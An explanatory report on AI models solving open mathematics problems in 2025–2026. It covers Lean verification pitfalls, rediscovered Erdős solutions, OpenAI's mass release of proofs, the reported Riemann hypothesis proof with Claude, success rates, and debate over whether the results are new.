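Computers now do much of this checking. One verifier is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes a proof in enough detail for a small program to confirm every step. A model may produce thousands of faulty arguments, but the program accepts only valid ones.

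Lean does not check that a formal statement matches the problem people had in mind. For example, when Lean subtracts counting numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0. A statement that overlooks this may be trivial even if the original question was hard. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' AI agents reported 2,616 solutions in late November 2026. The website's activity page includes valid proofs of wrongly stated questions.

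The risk is smaller for famous problems, because many people compare the formal statement with the original. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the Lean statement of one major result about prime numbers takes only nine lines and uses the standard library's definitions.

### Problems that only seemed to be open

Many early AI results solved problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists these problems on a website, where a problem marked "open" may already have a solution that nobody has pointed out. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. The model had found them in existing papers, which is useful but involves no new mathematics.

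Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar mistake that December. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, posted GPT-5.2's proof of a problem they believed was unsolved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. In January 2026 they posted a solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier one.

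A larger study that month used Google's Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open. It reported five seemingly new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine reports four and nine, presumably because one of the five also turned out to have been published before. At this stage, a problem that a model could solve was more likely to have an overlooked published solution than to be unsolved.

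A literature search cannot rule out unpublished sources either. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. An academic working on a rival proof then suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. These doubts matter less for the best-known problems, because a published solution would have been famous.

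Some of the models' failures came from the prompt. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. OpenAI later took a similar approach, with a prompt telling the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if it was "open", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI*. Models probably do worse when told a problem is unsolved because text about famous open problems rarely ends with a solution, so a model trained to continue such text learns to predict failure.

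### A familiar formula applied to primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. He asked whether this total is always at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro gave Price a proof that it is.

The proof depends on a formula that number theorists have long used to study primes:

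log n = Σ Λ(q), summed over the divisors q of n

Here Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. For n = 12, the prime powers that divide n are 2, 4 and 3, and their Λ values, log 2, log 2 and log 3, add up to log 12. Dividing each value by log 12 gives the probabilities 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. They define a random walk that starts at 12, divides by 2, 4 or 3 with these probabilities, and then repeats the procedure from the new number.

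Every number on such a walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. If the walks start from large enough, suitably chosen numbers, the chance of passing through a large number m is close to 1/(m log m). Adding these chances over a primitive set gives the chance that a walk meets the set, which cannot exceed 1, and this gives the bound Erdős asked about.

The formula and random walks were standard tools in related fields, but no one had applied this formula to primitive sets, so the proof is a clear example of a new combination. Its short length also shows that a problem specialists have worked on may stay open because nobody tried the right tool. Price could not judge the proof himself, and mathematicians including Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman joined him and Barreto in writing it up.

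### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7². A point deep inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at distance √65, since the two steps in each sum can be taken in either order and each in either direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances.

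Larger grids allow more neighbours per point, but this number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements in which the number of neighbours per point grows like a fixed power of n.

The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. The grid construction already has a simple interpretation in that field, but Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied the field's deeper ideas to this problem. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He thought no earlier AI proof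 had come close to that standard.

Other mathematicians used the idea to substantially improve the result within weeks, and Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. The model had connected two existing fields in a way that led to further results, which a lucky counterexample would not do.

Three months earlier, the mathematician Lauren Williams had said that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" to problems far from those already solved. She was helping to organise First Proof, a test built from ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). Her description of AI was soon out of date, as was that of Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had told Epoch AI in January that a gold medal at the International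 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was a good baseline for what models could do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The sum of Λ(n) for every n up to X is close to X, and the hypothesis implies that the difference is never much more than √X. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine this difference. The relevant zeros all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2.

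In October 2026, OpenAI took a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis with a proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. For X = 10¹⁶, the result limits the difference between the number of primes up to X and its standard estimate to roughly 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁸. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

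Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the full hypothesis, which he released on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was correct. Others later compressed it to 76,000 lines, according to Defector.

Alpöge wrote that the proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 method for a related problem, counting an equation's solutions among the remainders after division by a prime p. For an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1, the number of solutions is always within 2√p of p, or within about 200 if p is near 10,000. Mathematicians regard this bound as the Riemann hypothesis for a simpler number system.

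Stepanov's idea is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there m times over, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

N·m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

If m is 100 and D is 1,020,000, there are at most 10,200 solutions. Finding a low-degree polynomial with many repeated zeros takes skill. Mathematicians confirm that a zero is repeated by checking that the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method did not extend to the original hypothesis.

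Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. There they replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then proposed the step that amazed Alpöge most, a chain of length √X. Alpöge wrote that Claude supplied tens of such steps and "far outpaced" him near the end.

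An expert made the first strategic choices, so the proof is not a clean test of what a model can do alone. But he did not know most of the argument in advance. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

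In a March 2026 interview, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). This report would call the first a new concept and the second a new combination. Alpöge describes joining Stepanov's method to the theory of theta lifts, which would be at least a new combination.

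It is too early to say whether the proof also contains a new concept. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics", but that nobody could yet tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. Both spoke within days of the release, before anyone had read the full argument.

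The history of Stepanov's problem gives a reason to expect a mixed answer. In the 1940s, André Weil rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry to prove a theorem about counting solutions to equations. Stepanov later proved important cases of it with little more than polynomials. Solving a deep problem is therefore not by itself evidence of new concepts, since a theorem first proved by building a theory may have another proof that needs no new theory.

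### Hundreds of results in one release

Individual successes could be exceptions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from across mathematics, after giving a single model about 4,000 problems. Most of the manuscripts came from one prompt each, and the average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of running a publicly available model. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

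OpenAI described 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42 percent, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* gives 127, or 34 percent. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The results without Lean proofs deserve more caution, but those with Lean proofs are too numerous to be a few lucky hits.

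In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. In the previous six months, during the wave of AI results, people and machines together had resolved 32 of them, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides a second comparison. Among notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia, half were resolved about every 100 years. At that rate, the expected number of solutions among 100 problems in six months is

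100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35

The two lists contain different problems, so the comparison is rough, but 32 is about 90 times as many.

Counterexamples, which a long search can find by hitting on one object that breaks a conjecture, made up only about a fifth of the AI results in two counts. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they accounted for a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, the share was 78 of 372, or 21 percent.

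### Missing data on failures

Companies choose which results to publish, so published successes do not show how often a model fails. OpenAI presented ten results in August 2026 and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1 to 5 percent.

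A few projects have published how many problems they tried.

| Project | Problems tried | Solved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini study, January 2026 | 700 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI release, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3 |

These shares do not measure progress directly, because the problems differ in difficulty. The last row includes partial solutions, and counting only full solutions lowers its share to about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent. Without the list of problems, outsiders cannot tell whether the 4,000 problems were harder or the earlier figure overstated the success rate.

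One success already refutes the claim that a learned system can never solve an open problem. The failures matter for a narrower claim, that models succeed only where existing mathematical tools are enough. If experts expect most of the roughly 3,600 problems the model did not solve to need new theories, that would support the narrower claim. If those problems are much like the solved ones, the model may have just needed more attempts, since most problems got only one prompt. OpenAI has not released the data needed to tell which is true.

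In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had obtained a new result about the zeta function's zeros as a by-product. Anthropic describes the result as extending the reach of mathematicians' earlier ideas. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

Searches for record-breaking elliptic curves also show the limits. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank 1.

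Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to a November article in Quanta Magazine. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This kind of search suits machines because a program can check any candidate, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes finding curves of large rank among its automatically checked open problems. The new records do not settle the deeper question of whether ranks have a limit.

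### New devices and old techniques

In *What the Machine Invented*, Ying Xie (2026) of Kennesaw State University tried to find out how much in OpenAI's release was new. Xie selected 38 of the 372 problems, mostly famous ones. An AI system read each proof, picked out up to three devices that made it work, and searched earlier papers for anything similar. It then graded each device as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear.

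The model repeatedly applied established theorems in unfamiliar settings. For example, it settled a long-standing question about an infinite group, Thompson's group F, using a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least some fixed distance. The search found no precedent for some other techniques. Most researchers had hoped to determine whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions by defining the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's argument avoids this step, and Xie grades its main technique as new. The proof has no Lean version.

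Some of the ideas that seemed new were rediscoveries. Xie found several constructions close to earlier work that the manuscripts did not cite, although the source sometimes appeared in the summary of the model's reasoning. The survey found no new foundational theory comparable to the largest ones of recent decades. An AI system made these initial judgements, and its searches were incomplete, so a technique graded as new may still have a precedent.

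Nobody has sorted human proofs of similarly famous problems in the same way, so the survey has no comparison group. Most of those proofs would probably also combine known techniques with a few new devices. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse again and again. He had found one of his own tricks in two of the AI solutions, on problems that he thought could not be further apart, and still called those solutions "deeply creative".

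In November, Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist, told Globes in *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose. Shashua runs an AI company, and his claim is hard to verify. But it resembles professional Go players' reaction to AlphaGo's move 37, and like that reaction, it describes an unexpected choice among existing options.

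### Building theories and choosing questions

Many mathematicians see their work as both solving problems and building theory, which means finding concepts that explain why many statements are true. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem of his own that was "shockingly easy to prove" once he had the right preliminaries. The difficult part was deciding what to define. A test that gives a model a fixed statement to prove does not reward deciding what to define.

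People also wrote all the problems in OpenAI's set. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, argues in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* that struggling with a problem produces tools, detours and new questions, while AI models "just skip to the end". Twenty-eight Fields medallists had similarly warned after the Navier–Stokes result that companies could end lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

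DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes part of mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. In their view, hundreds of unread proofs are "dead logical artifacts", and their number makes it harder for mathematicians to find the ones worth reading.

Their concern about attention is reasonable, since some of the manuscripts run to 200 pages. But the claim that such proofs are sterile has not held up well. Within weeks of the release, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* summarised OpenAI's 199-page argument and strengthened the result. Xie describes using a lemma from another manuscript to prove a further theorem about circuits. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the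 372 results could do all sorts of new things with them.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Tao says the most valuable stage comes when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". The Riemann proof shows how much the two can differ, since Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Finding that route may require new concepts, which people or machines could supply.

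Litt has compared mathematics to a library that holds every possible book. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, used the comparison to defend Alpöge, who in his view had found the right book without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. Any mathematician who proves a theorem could be said to have found the proof in this library, because it contains every finite string of symbols. The achievement is finding the right book, since nearly all of them are nonsense.

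Gowers judged the unit-distance proof by the ordinary standard for a human paper, and it passed. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for people, under which an evaluator would give credit only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce, such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation, creating concepts or organising a theory. This may be a sensible way to assess a mathematician who uses AI, but it cannot test machines, because anything a machine learns to do would stop earning credit.

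A fixed version of the stricter test would be whether a piece of work introduces a concept that other mathematicians then need. No AI result has clearly passed this test so far, though few are more than six months old and a concept can take decades to prove useful. Most published human mathematics would fail too, because a typical paper extends a known method or applies it to a new case. Boden similarly estimated that even celebrated scientists spend most of their time exploring ways of thinking that someone else had introduced.
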